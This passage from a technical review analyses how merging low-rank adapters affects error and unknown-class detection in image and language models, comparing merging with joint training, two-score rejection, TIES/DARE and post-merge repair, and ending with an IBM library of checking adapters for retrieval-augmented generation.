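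The mistake may do less harm in practice than the example suggests. Zhu and Zhang also merged adapters in which they had trained both matrices, so the two A matrices differed, and AURC was slightly better than with A fixed. They don't say whether they averaged factors or products in that test. *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) averaged the factors of language-model adapters. Adapters that started from different random A matrices merged only slightly worse than those that started from the same one.

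### Results of the merge

The table compares the merged ResNet-18 with whichever single adapter did better on each measure, at the mildest corruption severity. AURC is multiplied by 1,000, and the other figures are percentages.

| Measure | CIFAR-10, merged | CIFAR-10, better single adapter | CIFAR-100, merged | CIFAR-100, better single adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 90.77 | 90.53 (AugMix) | 70.25 | 70.48 (AugMix) |
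| AURC, known classes | 16.27 | 18.05 (AugMix) | 107.13 | 102.55 (AugMix) |
| AUROC, right v. wrong | 91.40 | 90.47 (AugMix) | 83.95 | 84.52 (AugMix) |
| AUROC, known v. unknown | 93.68 | 96.06 (outlier) | 83.51 | 82.41 (outlier) |
| AURC, all failures | 28.68 | 36.62 (AugMix) | 129.64 | 141.23 (AugMix) |

Merging gives the lowest AURC over all failures on both datasets, 22% below the AugMix adapter on CIFAR-10 and 8% below it on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, however, the merged network is worse than the outlier adapter at detecting unknown classes. The difference in AUROC is modest, but at a threshold that accepts 95% of known-class images, the merged network also accepts 22.4% of unknown-class images, compared with 15.5% for the outlier adapter. On CIFAR-100, the merged network is slightly worse than the AugMix adapter on corrupted images of known classes.

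The merged network uses each adapter at half strength but keeps far more than half of each one's benefit. On CIFAR-100, it keeps 95% of the accuracy that the AugMix adapter added, and it detects unknown classes better than the outlier adapter does at full strength. This may be partly because the adapters overlap, since the AugMix adapter also improved detection of unknown classes. It may also be partly because averaging separately trained weights often helps, whatever losses they were trained with. Merging two AugMix adapters trained with different random seeds would show how much averaging alone helps, but Zhu and Zhang do not report that control.

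These results suggest that the ranking error in the truck example is uncommon. On CIFAR-100, the merged network has a higher AUROC for unknown classes than the outlier adapter, which would be unlikely if the merged network often gave unknown objects more confidence than corrupted known ones.

As corruption gets more severe, the merged network's advantage in AURC over the AugMix adapter grows on CIFAR-10, from 7.9 at the mildest severity to 11.2 at the third, but shrinks on CIFAR-100, from 11.6 to 5.4. Merging is still better in every case, though the AugMix adapter alone does nearly as well on badly corrupted CIFAR-100 images.

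The improvement is smaller on the other base models. The table gives AURC over all failures, again under mild corruption.

| Base model and data | AugMix adapter | Outlier adapter | Merged | Reduction from AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 200 ImageNet classes | 166.5 | 180.2 | 159.7 | 4% |
| ResNet-50, 500 ImageNet classes | 236.3 | 265.1 | 229.9 | 3% |
| ViT-B16, CIFAR-100 | 46.1 | not reported | 43.4 | 6% |

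Zhu and Zhang do not report how much results vary between runs, so any one of these small differences could be due to chance. But they all go in the same direction, as do both CIFAR results with ResNet-18, which makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

The merged adapters also compare well with methods that train the whole network from scratch. OpenMix, which also learns from outlier images, was the strongest of these on both datasets. Its AURC was 29.5 on CIFAR-10 and 134.2 on CIFAR-100, slightly above the merged network's.

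### Merging compared with joint training

A developer could avoid merging by training once on both losses. Zhu and Zhang claim that merging works better, but their comparison only partly supports this. The table gives results on CIFAR-100 at two severities. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates correct predictions from all failures.

| Method | AURC, severity 1 | AUROC, severity 1 | AURC, severity 2 | AUROC, severity 2 |
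|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix loss, all weights trained | 133.68 | 85.05 | 146.83 | 83.92 |
| Both losses, all weights trained | 138.92 | 85.40 | 142.66 | 84.52 |
| Two adapters, merged | 129.64 | 87.29 | 149.14 | 85.77 |

Zhu and Zhang treat AURC as the most important measure. The merged network has a better AURC than the jointly trained network at severity 1 but a worse one at severity 2. The merged network has the higher AUROC at both severities, so the jointly trained network probably makes up for weaker ranking at severity 2 by classifying more images correctly. The jointly trained network's AURC rises by only 4 points between the two severities, while the merged network's rises by 20. Zhu and Zhang do not report joint training at severity 3, where its lead might well have been larger.

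The joint baseline also differs from the merged network in two ways, because it trained on both losses together and updated all the weights instead of rank-4 adapters. A fairer test would train one rank-4 adapter on both losses, but nobody has done this. If the adapters share A, a single rank-4 adapter could have learned the merged B, so both methods could reach the same weights. If joint training still did worse, the cause would have to be the combined loss or the optimiser.

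The weight given to each loss could also matter a lot. Adding the outlier loss raised the fully trained network's AUROC by only 0.35 points at severity 1, so this network seems to have learned little from the outliers. The two losses may have conflicted, as Zhu and Zhang argue, or the outlier loss may have had too little weight. They do not report the weights they used, and trying several would help distinguish these explanations.

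The theoretical argument for merging is weaker than the experiments. It relies on the two tasks having different best rejection rules, but the merged network also uses its largest class probability for both decisions. The lower bound proved in *The Best of Both Worlds* applies to any such classifier, however its weights were produced, so merging may give a better compromise between the tasks but still requires one.

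In language models, joint training has done better than merging adapters. Zhang and colleagues split the training data of eight English tasks into two unbalanced subsets, trained an adapter on each and merged the two. The merged adapter beat the two adapters' average score on every task. But a single adapter trained on the full data beat the merged adapter on every task, by 87.1% to 73.5% on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The merged adapters had been trained on the same task with the same loss, so the result may not carry over to adapters trained for different failures. It does suggest that merging should be tested against joint training.

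The better argument for merging is convenience. A developer can change the balance between the two adapters in seconds, whereas joint training needs a new run for each balance. A team that already has a corruption adapter can also add an outlier adapter later without redoing the original training.

### Changing the mixture

Raising *a* from 0 towards 1 makes the merged network better at detecting unknown classes but worse at detecting errors on corrupted images. On CIFAR-100, Zhu and Zhang found good overall results for any *a* between 0.4 and 0.6. This wide range is useful because developers rarely have examples of the failures that will occur, so they cannot tune *a* precisely.

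In this rule the two weights always add up to 1, so strengthening one adapter weakens the other. Zhu and Zhang's general formula allows any set of weights, including both adapters at full strength, but they report no results for that.

The merged network also has to handle clean images. When Zhu and Zhang added these to the test, the merged network's AURC was 20.9 on CIFAR-10 and 121.9 on CIFAR-100, compared with 27.5 and 133.7 for the AugMix adapter. On CIFAR-100, however, it detected errors on clean images slightly less well than the base model did.

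To repair this, Zhu and Zhang trained a third adapter with a method that looks for flat minima, meaning weights around which the loss stays low. Adding it to the merge brought error detection on clean images back to about the base model's level. They report results for this three-way merge only on clean images, so its effect on corrupted images and unknown classes is unclear. If the merge weights still sum to 1, adding a third adapter must weaken the other two.

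Zhu and Zhang also subtracted a multiple of the outlier adapter from the CIFAR-100 network with the AugMix adapter. Detection of unknown classes got worse, while detection of misclassified images, clean or corrupted, hardly changed. This is evidence that the outlier adapter's update mostly affects one kind of failure, at least when it is subtracted. Adding the same adapter at full strength had lowered accuracy on corrupted images.

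Subtraction is more obviously useful when the adapter has learned something undesirable. Zhang and colleagues trained an adapter for GPT-2, an early language model, on toxic comments and then subtracted it. The share of toxic outputs fell from 5.8% for the original model to 0.1%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. To subtract the adapter, they reversed the sign of B only, because reversing both B and A would have left the adapter's effect unchanged.

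Setting all the mixing weights to zero recovers the base model exactly, but the two adapters cannot be recovered from the merged matrix alone. Anyone who may later want to change a, or remove only one adapter, therefore needs to keep both B matrices.

### One confidence score or two

Every result so far uses one confidence score, the largest class probability, to catch both misclassifications and unknown classes. Zhu and Zhang also tried the energy score, which is designed for unknown classes and computed from all the logits together, on the CIFAR-10 network with the AugMix adapter. It was better at detecting unknown classes, raising AUROC from 87.9% to 89.7%, but worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, lowering AUROC from 90.5% to 84.2%.

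*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposes using two scores. One estimates whether the image belongs to a known class, and the other estimates whether the predicted label is right. The system accepts a prediction only if each score passes its own threshold.

Five invented images show why this can help. The first four belong to known classes.

| Image | Label score | Known-class score | Right response |
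|---|---|---|---|
| Known, labelled correctly | 0.95 | 0.90 | accept |
| Known, labelled correctly | 0.90 | 0.60 | accept |
| Known, labelled correctly | 0.85 | 0.80 | accept |
| Known, labelled wrongly | 0.50 | 0.85 | reject |
| Unknown | 0.97 | 0.30 | reject |

Thresholds of 0.85 on the label score and 0.60 on the known-class score, used together, accept all three correct predictions and nothing else. Any single threshold that accepts all three also accepts the unknown image if it is on the label score, or the wrong label if it is on the known-class score.

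Li and colleagues turn this into two measures. For any pair of thresholds, precision P is the share of accepted predictions that are correct, and recall R is the number of correct accepted predictions divided by the number of known-class images. DS-F1 is the highest value of 2PR/(P + R) over all pairs of thresholds. In the example it is 0.86, while the best value with either score alone is 0.75.

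DS-AURC is the two-score version of AURC. It takes the lowest error rate that any pair of thresholds achieves for each share of known-class images accepted, then averages these rates. Accepted images of unknown classes count as errors. Because coverage here counts only known-class images, these figures are not comparable with Zhu and Zhang's AURC.

With the best thresholds, two scores can never do worse than one on either measure, because setting one threshold very low switches that score off. Finding those thresholds requires the test labels, which nobody has in practice, so Li and colleagues also chose thresholds on validation data and applied them to different data. The known classes were CIFAR-100 throughout, but the unknown images were from CIFAR-10 in validation and were handwritten digits in the test. The table gives the F1 score in percent. ReAct is a known-class score that limits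 unusually large activations inside the network.

| Score | Best on validation data | Same thresholds on test data | Best possible on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 31.5 | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 31.7 | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 33.2 | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Using both scores still helps by about one point, but the two-score system loses six points when its thresholds are imperfect. Choosing good thresholds therefore matters more here than adding a second score.

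How much a second score helps also depends on how closely the unknown classes resemble the known ones. Near-miss classes are similar to them, as CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles are for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Far classes, such as digits or textures, look very different. The table gives DS-AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for the largest probability alone and combined with the best second score. DeiT-B and DINOv3 are both vision transformers, and DINOv3 is newer and larger.

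| Base model and data | Unknown classes | One score | Two scores | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | near-miss | 202.4 | 196.5 | 3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | far | 367.6 | 313.1 | 15% |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | near-miss | 241.4 | 226.2 | 6% |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | far | 98.1 | 77.3 | 21% |
| DINOv3, ImageNet | near-miss | 168.3 | 146.4 | 13% |
| DINOv3, ImageNet | far | 48.1 | 39.3 | 18% |

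Li and colleagues conclude that a second score helps a lot with far classes and only marginally with near-miss ones. That is a fair description of the first two models, but with DINOv3 the benefits are not very different. A stronger base model may represent small differences between classes well enough for a second score to use them. (All the reductions are somewhat optimistic, because each uses the score that did best on the test data.)

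They also report that scores designed for unknown classes work very badly as the label score. With the largest probability as the label score and ViM, a score designed for unknown classes, as the known-class score, DS-AURC on near-miss classes was 198.4. Swapping the two scores gave 673.0. These figures can't both be right, because the system accepts an image only if both scores pass, and swapping their roles doesn't change which sets of images it can accept. A software error seems likely, and the energy-score result above is better evidence for their conclusion.

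Better training can help more than a second score. SURE+, a training recipe from Li and colleagues, uses two kinds of image blending, a search for flat minima and a running average of the weights, but no outlier images. With the largest probability as the only score, it lowered the CIFAR-100 network's DS-AURC from 202.4 to 173.5 on near-miss classes, about five times the improvement from the best second score. On far classes the two improvements were about equal, and combining SURE+ with a second score reduced DS-AURC further, from 314.0 to 252.9.

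Most of the improvement on near-miss classes probably came from better classification of known classes. Accuracy rose from 77.3% to 81.7%, while AUROC for near-miss classes rose by only 1.2 points.

SURE+ also suggests that it may help to recompute a ResNet's batch normalisation statistics after merging adapters. These statistics record the average and spread of each internal signal, and changing the weights can make them wrong. When Li and colleagues switched to a running average of the weights, DS-AURC on far classes rose from 352.5 to 420.1. Recomputing the statistics with one pass over the training images brought it back to 355.6. Zhu and Zhang do not mention doing this after merging, and it might improve their ResNet results with little computation.

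A developer could get the two scores from the two adapters by keeping them separate and running both on every image. It would take less compute to keep the merged network and calculate a second score from its internal activations in the same pass. Li and colleagues leave combining outlier exposure with two scores to future work, so neither version has results yet.

Unknown classes that closely resemble the known ones would be the most informative test, but the unknown images in Zhu and Zhang's CIFAR experiments all come from dissimilar classes. Even on these, the merged CIFAR-100 network accepts 51% of unknown images at a threshold that accepts 95% of known-class images.

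## What general merging experiments imply for larger sets of adapters

Zhu and Zhang's results come from merging two image adapters, plus one test with three. Covering more sources of failure would mean merging more adapters, and a plain average of N adapters reduces each to 1/N of its strength. Researchers have merged eight or more at once, but nearly always for unrelated tasks, such as recognising cars and reading traffic signs. Their experiments are useful evidence on what goes wrong as a set grows, but are less informative about confidence because most measured only task performance.

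### How one adapter disturbs another

Let h₁ be the input that reaches a layer when the network works on the first adapter's task. As Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, point out, adding a second adapter changes the layer's output to

(W + B₁A₁)h₁ + B₂A₂h₁

The first part is what the layer would return with only the right adapter. The second part is interference, a change from an adapter that was not trained on this kind of input. Interference does the most damage when it points opposite to B₁A₁h₁ and cancels it.

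The next layer then receives altered inputs and adds an error of its own. *FEATCAL* (2026) defines feature drift as the difference between the merged network's internal signals and those of the separately trained network. It splits the drift at each layer into a local mismatch, caused by that layer's weights, and drift passed on from earlier layers. Suppose a separately trained network has two layers that each double a number, while the merged layers multiply by 1.8. From an input of 1, the separate network gets 4 and the merged one gets 3.24, a drift of −0.76. The second layer's own mismatch contributes 1.8 × 2 − 4 = −0.40, and the first layer's error contributes 1.8 × (1.8 − 2) = −0.36.

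### Orthogonal weights and orthogonal behaviour

Many merging methods are designed to reduce interference by making updates orthogonal. Two updates are orthogonal if their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching entries, is zero. Dividing the dot product by the product of the two updates' norms gives their cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1.

Orthogonal updates can still cancel each other on some inputs. For example, in a layer with inputs x₁ and x₂ and two outputs, one adapter could add (x₁, 0) to the output and another could add (−x₂, 0). The update matrices are orthogonal because each has one nonzero entry, in a different position. On the input (1, 0), only the first adapter changes the output. But on (1, 1), the first adds (1, 0) and the second adds (−1, 0), so the total change is zero.

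Making the outputs orthogonal doesn't solve the problem either. If the second adapter adds (0, −x₂) instead, the two additions are orthogonal for every input. But if the next layer sums the two numbers it receives, the additions contribute 1 − 1 = 0 for the input (1, 1), so the adapters cancel one layer later.

Zhang and Zhou therefore take the inputs into account. Before training an adapter, they collect internal signals from the other tasks, find the r directions in which those signals are weakest, and use them as the starting rows of A. The adapter then responds only weakly to the other tasks' inputs. With eight English tasks on RoBERTa-large, this raised the average score of the summed adapters from 70.0 to 76.6, compared with 88.1 for separate adapters. On T5-large, another language model, the score rose only from 53.0 to 55.8. They let A change during training because freezing it hurt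 performance on the adapter's own task.

Zhu and Zhang seem to have done the opposite by sharing A, which ties both adapters to the same input directions. One could instead choose the outlier adapter's A so that it responds weakly to corrupted images of known classes. How well that worked would depend on how differently the network represents outliers and these corrupted images, and it often represents them similarly.

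Cao, Truong and Lizarraga (2025), in *Efficient Modular Learning through Naive LoRA Summation*, are more optimistic about weights alone. They expected independently trained adapters to be nearly orthogonal, so that adding them would work. They trained rank-4 adapters for GPT-2 Small on questions and answers about mathematics, medicine and finance, then added them at full strength. The table compares the sum with one adapter trained on the combined data. Perplexity is e raised to the NLL per token, so lower is better. Similarity is the root mean square of the cosines over 36 matrices.

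| Domains | Trained together | Added | Change | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and medicine | 482.9 | 438.9 | −9% | 0.051 |
| Mathematics and finance | 93.8 | 98.1 | +5% | 0.058 |
| Finance and medicine | 205.6 | 262.3 | +28% | 0.071 |
| All three | 127.8 | 191.3 | +50% | not reported |

Addition does worse as similarity rises, which fits the theory. However, this pattern rests on three points, which would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. It also disappeared when a single-domain adapter was added to one trained on the other two domains. The baseline is weak too. Its perplexity of 483 makes it as uncertain as a random choice among 483 tokens, and the sum of two adapters can have twice the rank of the jointly trained one. The jump to 50% with a third adapter is more worrying for anyone planning a larger set.

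The adapters were also less independent than a cosine similarity of 0.05 suggests, because two random matrices of this size would typically have a cosine below 0.001. In one group of matrices, the mathematics and medicine adapters reached cosines of up to 0.13, perhaps because both had learned the same question-and-answer format.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, tested orthogonality by making the adapters' outputs exactly perpendicular. For each number in a layer's output, their method randomly lets at most one adapter contribute and scales up what remains to compensate. They trained 30 adapters for the image generator SDXL, each for one object or animal, and merged every pair. They generated 1,740 images per method, each meant to show both subjects in a pair.

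They compared this with direct addition and with ordinary dropout, which discards the same share of each adapter's output but lets the adapters overlap. Five people chose the image that better represented both subjects. Direct addition won 81% of comparisons with the orthogonal method and 84% of those with dropout, and it also scored best on all five measures of image quality. It probably won because the other two methods discard half of each adapter's output. Comparing the orthogonal method with dropout better isolates the effect of orthogonality, and the orthogonal method won only 52.7% of those comparisons.

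The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both found that simply adding two adapters together can work. They differ on whether orthogonality is the reason. The image experiment is stronger evidence on that point because it changed orthogonality directly. Cao and colleagues only observed that less similar adapters merged better, which could also happen because their domains had less in common. The tests also differ in what they require of the adapters. A question about finance mostly needs one adapter, and the others only have to not interfere. An image of two subjects needs both adapters to work together, and orthogonality does not help with that.

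Orthogonality may still help when each input needs only one adapter. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) made existing adapters more orthogonal without data, and the merged model's accuracy rose. *LoRI* (2025) builds adapters that are nearly orthogonal from the start, but reports that even these interfere slightly. For failure handling, it would be more informative to run corrupted images through the network and measure how much the outlier adapter changes each layer's output.

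### TIES, DARE and inputs that need two adapters

Two older methods, TIES and DARE, are the usual baselines for merging. *TIES-Merging* (2023) deals with adapters that push the same weight in opposite directions. As *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) sets out, it has three steps:

1. Set each adapter's smallest changes to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and keep the sign of the total.
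3. Average only the changes with that sign, then multiply by a chosen scale.

Suppose three adapters change one weight by +0.5, −0.2 and −0.1. The total is positive, so TIES keeps only the positive change and moves the weight by +0.5 before scaling. A plain average would move it by about +0.07. One adapter with a large change can therefore override two others that change the weight in the opposite direction.

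DARE, from *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), sets a random share p of each adapter's changes to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p, which keeps the expected change the same. With 90% of the changes dropped, internal signals in the models tested still had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the originals. If two adapters each keep a random 10% of their changes, they overlap on only 1% of the weights. Developers often apply DARE first and then the TIES vote.

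Both methods were designed for sets in which each input needs one adapter, but an image that is both blurred and of an unknown class needs two. Bohdal, Ozay and colleagues (2025) ran the closest language experiment in *Efficient Compositional Multi-tasking for On-device Large Language Models*. They used three models small enough for a phone, with 1 to 1.6 billion parameters, and separate rank-32 adapters for summarising, replying, translating and changing tone. Each test combined two of these tasks, such as writing a summary in Spanish. The table gives the percentage of outputs that a larger language model judged successful.

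| Method | Summary, translated | Summary, new tone | Reply, translated | Reply, new tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 0.4 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 33.7 |
| Linear merge | 0.3 | 2.7 | 12.8 | 41.9 |
| TIES | 0.8 | 6.1 | 8.3 | 47.9 |
| DARE | 0.7 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 41.8 |
| Learned scaling of each column | 17.2 | 2.8 | 31.9 | 43.2 |
| One adapter trained on the combined task | 49.9 | 16.1 | 65.7 | 47.1 |
| Two adapters used one after the other | 72.9 | 34.3 | 69.8 | 45.8 |
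| Linear merge plus trained correction | 65.2 | 34.3 | 63.8 | 45.4 |

The standard merges failed almost completely on translated summaries, typically producing models that either summarized or translated the text, but not both. The merged models matched the jointly trained adapter only on replies in a new tone, where the base model already succeeded a third of the time.

The linear merge averages A and B separately, which creates cross terms between adapters. These terms don't explain its failure, because a merge that avoids them by concatenating the factors also scored 0.3% on translated summaries.

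The last row adds a rank-4 update, shared across layers, to the merged adapters. Bohdal and colleagues call this "calibration", in a sense unrelated to confidence. The update takes up 0.3 megabytes, compared with 57 for a new adapter, but needs 10,000 examples of the combined task. Most of the benefit seems to come from those examples. The same small update still scored 63.2% on translated summaries when trained without the existing adapters. It also beat the much larger jointly trained adapter, which suggests that the joint adapter was undertrained, perhaps because its learning rate was ten times lower.

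Rejecting a blurred image of an unknown class should be easier than writing a translated summary, because the network only has to lower its confidence, which the outlier adapter already trains it to do. But the corruption adapter, which learned to keep predictions steady under distortion, may raise confidence again. Zhu and Zhang do not report separate results for such images. A developer could test for this by distorting some of the outliers, and could add those images to the training data if the merged network failed.

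### Merging eight adapters at once

Eight rank-16 adapters can add up to an update of rank 128, which developers often reduce to rank 16 with a singular value decomposition. In *Compress then Merge*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting loss of accuracy in CLIP, a model that matches images to written labels, using adapters for eight image datasets. Iso-C, a strong merging method, scored 75.9% before the reduction and 65.7% after it. These scores are normalised, meaning the merged model's accuracy on each task is divided by that of the task's own adapter, then averaged across tasks.

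The method from He and colleagues chooses the 16 directions before merging. It scales the eight updates to more similar sizes, then finds two matrices U and V, each with 16 perpendicular columns, such that products of the form UCVᵀ reproduce all eight scaled updates as closely as possible. Each original update ΔW becomes a 16-by-16 matrix, UᵀΔWV. A standard rule such as TIES merges these small matrices into one matrix M, and the final adapter is UMVᵀ. Finding U and V requires only the adapters, but He and colleagues tuned other settings on held-out data. With DARE and TIES as the merging rule, the method scored 70.7%, compared with 65.9% for the best version that merged first.

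The scaling step matters because a large update can dominate a small one. In *DisTaC*, Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) found that raising the learning rate tenfold made updates five to seven times larger. If two updates are orthogonal and one is six times larger, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the large one and 0.16 with the small one. Using the higher learning rate for just one of eight fully fine-tuned networks lowered the normalised accuracy of TIES from 82.0% to 66.4%. Yoshida and colleagues recommend shrinking the larger update. Corruption and outlier adapters train on different losses, so the sizes of their updates are worth comparing before averaging.

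*Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging* (Jeong, Lee and Yoon, 2026) reached 76.3% on the same eight datasets. Its method splits the adapters into rank-one components and learns a weight for each component. It has no labels to learn from, so it minimises the entropy of the merged model's predictions on each task's images, with more emphasis on the tasks the user cares about most.

Minimising entropy is a poor fit for failure handling. An outlier adapter is supposed to raise entropy on unknown classes, so if the unlabelled images include such classes, the method would learn to weaken that adapter. Even on known classes, the loss rewards confidence in wrong answers as much as in right ones.

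*FEATCAL* instead repairs a network after merging. It goes through the layers in order and runs a small set of inputs from each task i through both the merged network and that task's own network. It then chooses new weights V for the layer that minimise

Σᵢ ‖VXᵢ − WᵢTᵢ‖² + λ‖V − V₀‖²

Here Xᵢ holds the signals that reach the layer in the merged network, and Wᵢ is the weight matrix of the task's own network. Tᵢ is a blend of Xᵢ and the signals in the task's own network, so that no layer has to correct all the earlier drift at once. The last term keeps V close to V₀, a combination of the merged and base weights. The full method also balances the tasks' scales. V can be computed directly from a formula, so the repair needs no gradient training. It also needs no labels, but it needs all the separate networks.

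With 256 images per task, the repair took 53 seconds and raised average accuracy on the eight datasets from 67.5% to 85.5%, compared with 90.3% for the separate networks. Eight images per task were enough for 82.9%. The images should be clean, because accuracy on clean test images was only 74.2% when the calibration images were blurred.

Normalised accuracy makes merging look better than it is, because CLIP can already do some of these tasks without an adapter. The base accuracies in *FEATCAL* imply a normalised accuracy of about 61% for CLIP alone. The table therefore converts the results to ordinary accuracy and estimates how much of the gain from fine-tuning remains after merging.

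| Merge | Base model | Merged | Separate | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight adapters, added | 48% | 51% | 84% | 8% |
| Eight adapters, compressed then merged | 48% | 58% | 84% | 27% |
| Eight adapters, component weights learned | 48% | 63% | 84% | 41% |
| Eight fully fine-tuned networks, added | 48% | 68% | 90% | 46% |
| Eight fully fine-tuned networks, added and repaired | 48% | 86% | 90% | 89% |

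The shares are approximate because the base accuracies and adapter results come from different papers, but adding eight image adapters together seems to lose most of what they learned. On traffic signs, the compressed adapter is only about three points more accurate than CLIP alone. The repair keeps far more, but these CLIP results come from fully fine-tuned networks, which also merged better before the repair.

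The losses are smaller when the tasks are closer together and the base model is already good at them. *FEATCAL* also tests eight adapters for the GLUE tasks on FLAN-T5-large, a language model. The base model averaged 82.1%, plain addition 87.3% and separate adapters 89.6%, so addition kept about 70% of the gain from separate adapters. But merging can also leave a model worse than its base. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 68.5% on six benchmarks before any specialised training. Merging specialised versions of it lowered the average to 63.5%, and the repair raised it only to 65.8%.

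Newer methods improve on these. *CT-Merging* (2026) keeps both shared and task-specific directions, with a separate scale for each task, and had the best average in 10 of 11 settings. *Error-Subspace Calibration for Multi-Task Model Merging* (2026) trains small correction modules from 64 inputs per task without changing the merged weights. But comparing scores between papers is risky. On six language-inference tasks with Llama-3-8B, TIES has a normalised accuracy of 90.7% in He and colleagues' results and 70.6% in Jeong and colleagues'.

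Adapters for different failures share the same classes and much of the same training data, so they may merge more like the GLUE adapters than like those for cars and traffic signs. The repair method would also suit them, because a developer could use data left over from training to match the merged network to the corruption adapter on distorted images and to the outlier adapter on outliers. Images that resemble both distorted images and outliers would still call for conflicting changes to the weights.

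If a developer has data for tuning a merge, training a new adapter on that data may work just as well. Liu, Je and colleagues (*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, 2026) collected nearly 1,000 public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B and tried many ways of choosing and weighting them. The merges beat the base model but offered little benefit over a new adapter trained on the data used to set the merging weights. Existing adapters did help when some were highly relevant to the task.

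### Confidence after merging

None of these experiments tested whether a merged network rejects inputs it should not answer. Zhang and Zhou, He and colleagues, Jeong and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and *FEATCAL* measured task performance. Bohdal and colleagues measured text quality, and Zhang, Ding and colleagues measured image quality. Cao and colleagues measured perplexity, which depends on confidence but mixes calibration with how often the model predicts the right word.

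Yoshida and colleagues found that the confidence of the source networks affects merging. When they fine-tuned eight CLIP networks with label smoothing, which lowers confidence, the separate networks stayed about as accurate, but their normalised accuracy after merging with TIES fell from 82.0% to 62.0%. They therefore recommend making the networks overconfident before merging and calibrating the merged network afterwards.

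That order makes sense for ordinary task adapters, but it would defeat the purpose of an outlier adapter, which has to lower confidence on some inputs and not others. Zhu and Zhang's merge worked without this step, perhaps because outlier exposure lowers confidence mainly on unfamiliar images, while label smoothing lowers it on all images. Merging several calibrated adapters will probably still require calibrating the result again.

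The clearest evidence that merging can improve calibration comes from Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. They merged versions of the same language model from before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The tuning had made the models badly overconfident. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3's ECE rose from 2% to 53% after tuning, while its accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%.

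In its simplest form, their merge is

W(λ) = W_base + λ(W_instruct − W_base)

with λ between 0 and 1. Their main results use a spherical version, which moves between the two sets of weights along an arc, but the straight line gave similar results. For Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, λ = 0.7 gave an accuracy of 33.0%, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the instruction-tuned one. ECE fell from 32.0% with the instruction-tuned model to 6.5%. On the reasoning tasks of BBH, λ = 0.9 reduced ECE from 19.8% to 7.4% and left accuracy about the same, at 51.0%.

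The best λ varied between benchmarks, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. Hu and colleagues did find that 0.5 was a reasonable default. Moving the models towards the base model also made them worse at following instructions and more likely to produce toxic text. A fitted temperature might have lowered ECE without these side effects, but it could not have raised accuracy.

Hu and colleagues merged whole models, but the same idea is easy to try with an adapter. If W_instruct is W + BA, linear interpolation between the base and instruct models gives W + λBA, so the developer only has to multiply the adapter's update by λ. This could help when the base model is well calibrated and the adapter has made it overconfident. Their result is weaker evidence for combining adapters, because the instruct model was trained from the base model and neither was trained to handle a particular failure.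 It doesn't show that calibration learned by one adapter persists when another is added.

Folding even a single adapter into a network's weights can change the network's behaviour through rounding. Many language models store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format in which a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, so changes smaller than half a step are lost. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared folded and separate versions of 51 adapters trained to make language models ignore misleading cues. To pass, the two versions had to give the same answer on at least 99% of 3,406 prompts and differ by no more than two points on each of three main rates. Only three adapters passed. Most differences in the rates were small, but the effect of one training method was noticeably weaker after folding, apparently because its update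 consisted of many tiny changes.

Averaging makes the rounding problem worse, because each of eight adapters then contributes changes only an eighth as large. Storing the merged weights in 32 bits would avoid most of the rounding but double the memory they need. Keeping the adapters separate avoids folding them into the weights.

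## A library of separately trained checking adapters for one language model

A program that keeps its adapters separate can call each one when needed and use the base model for everything else. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes five adapters that IBM trained to work this way with Granite 3.2 8B Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model. IBM designed them for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a document collection and gives the model the passages it finds along with the user's question.

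Three of the adapters check for failures. Of the other two, one rewrites questions before the search and the other adds citations to finished answers. The base model still writes the answers. A checking adapter reads the conversation and outputs a verdict, and the surrounding program determines the response. Two adapters never change the same layer at once, so they can't interfere with each other as merged adapters do. It is still difficult to decide how the program should respond to several verdicts.

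| Adapter | Input | Output | Source of training labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Question, usually with its answer; passages optional | One of ten percentages, from 5% to 95% | A separate calibrator | Not stated |
| Hallucination | Conversation ending in an answer; passages | A faithfulness range for each sentence | Another model's judgement of whether the passages support the sentence | 8 |
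| Answerability | Conversation ending in a question; passages | "Answerable" or "unanswerable" | Human-written and synthetic conversations, filtered by a language model | 32 |

Faithfulness here means how well the passages support a sentence, scored from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The hallucination adapter also has separate outputs for sentences that tell the user the documents contain no answer and for sentences too short to judge.

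### Learning confidence from a separate calibrator

The uncertainty adapter learns to imitate a calibrator built with the method of Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*. A developer often lacks the labelled examples that temperature scaling needs, so Thermometer predicts a temperature from the questions alone:

T = (1/N) Σₙ ψ(hₙ)

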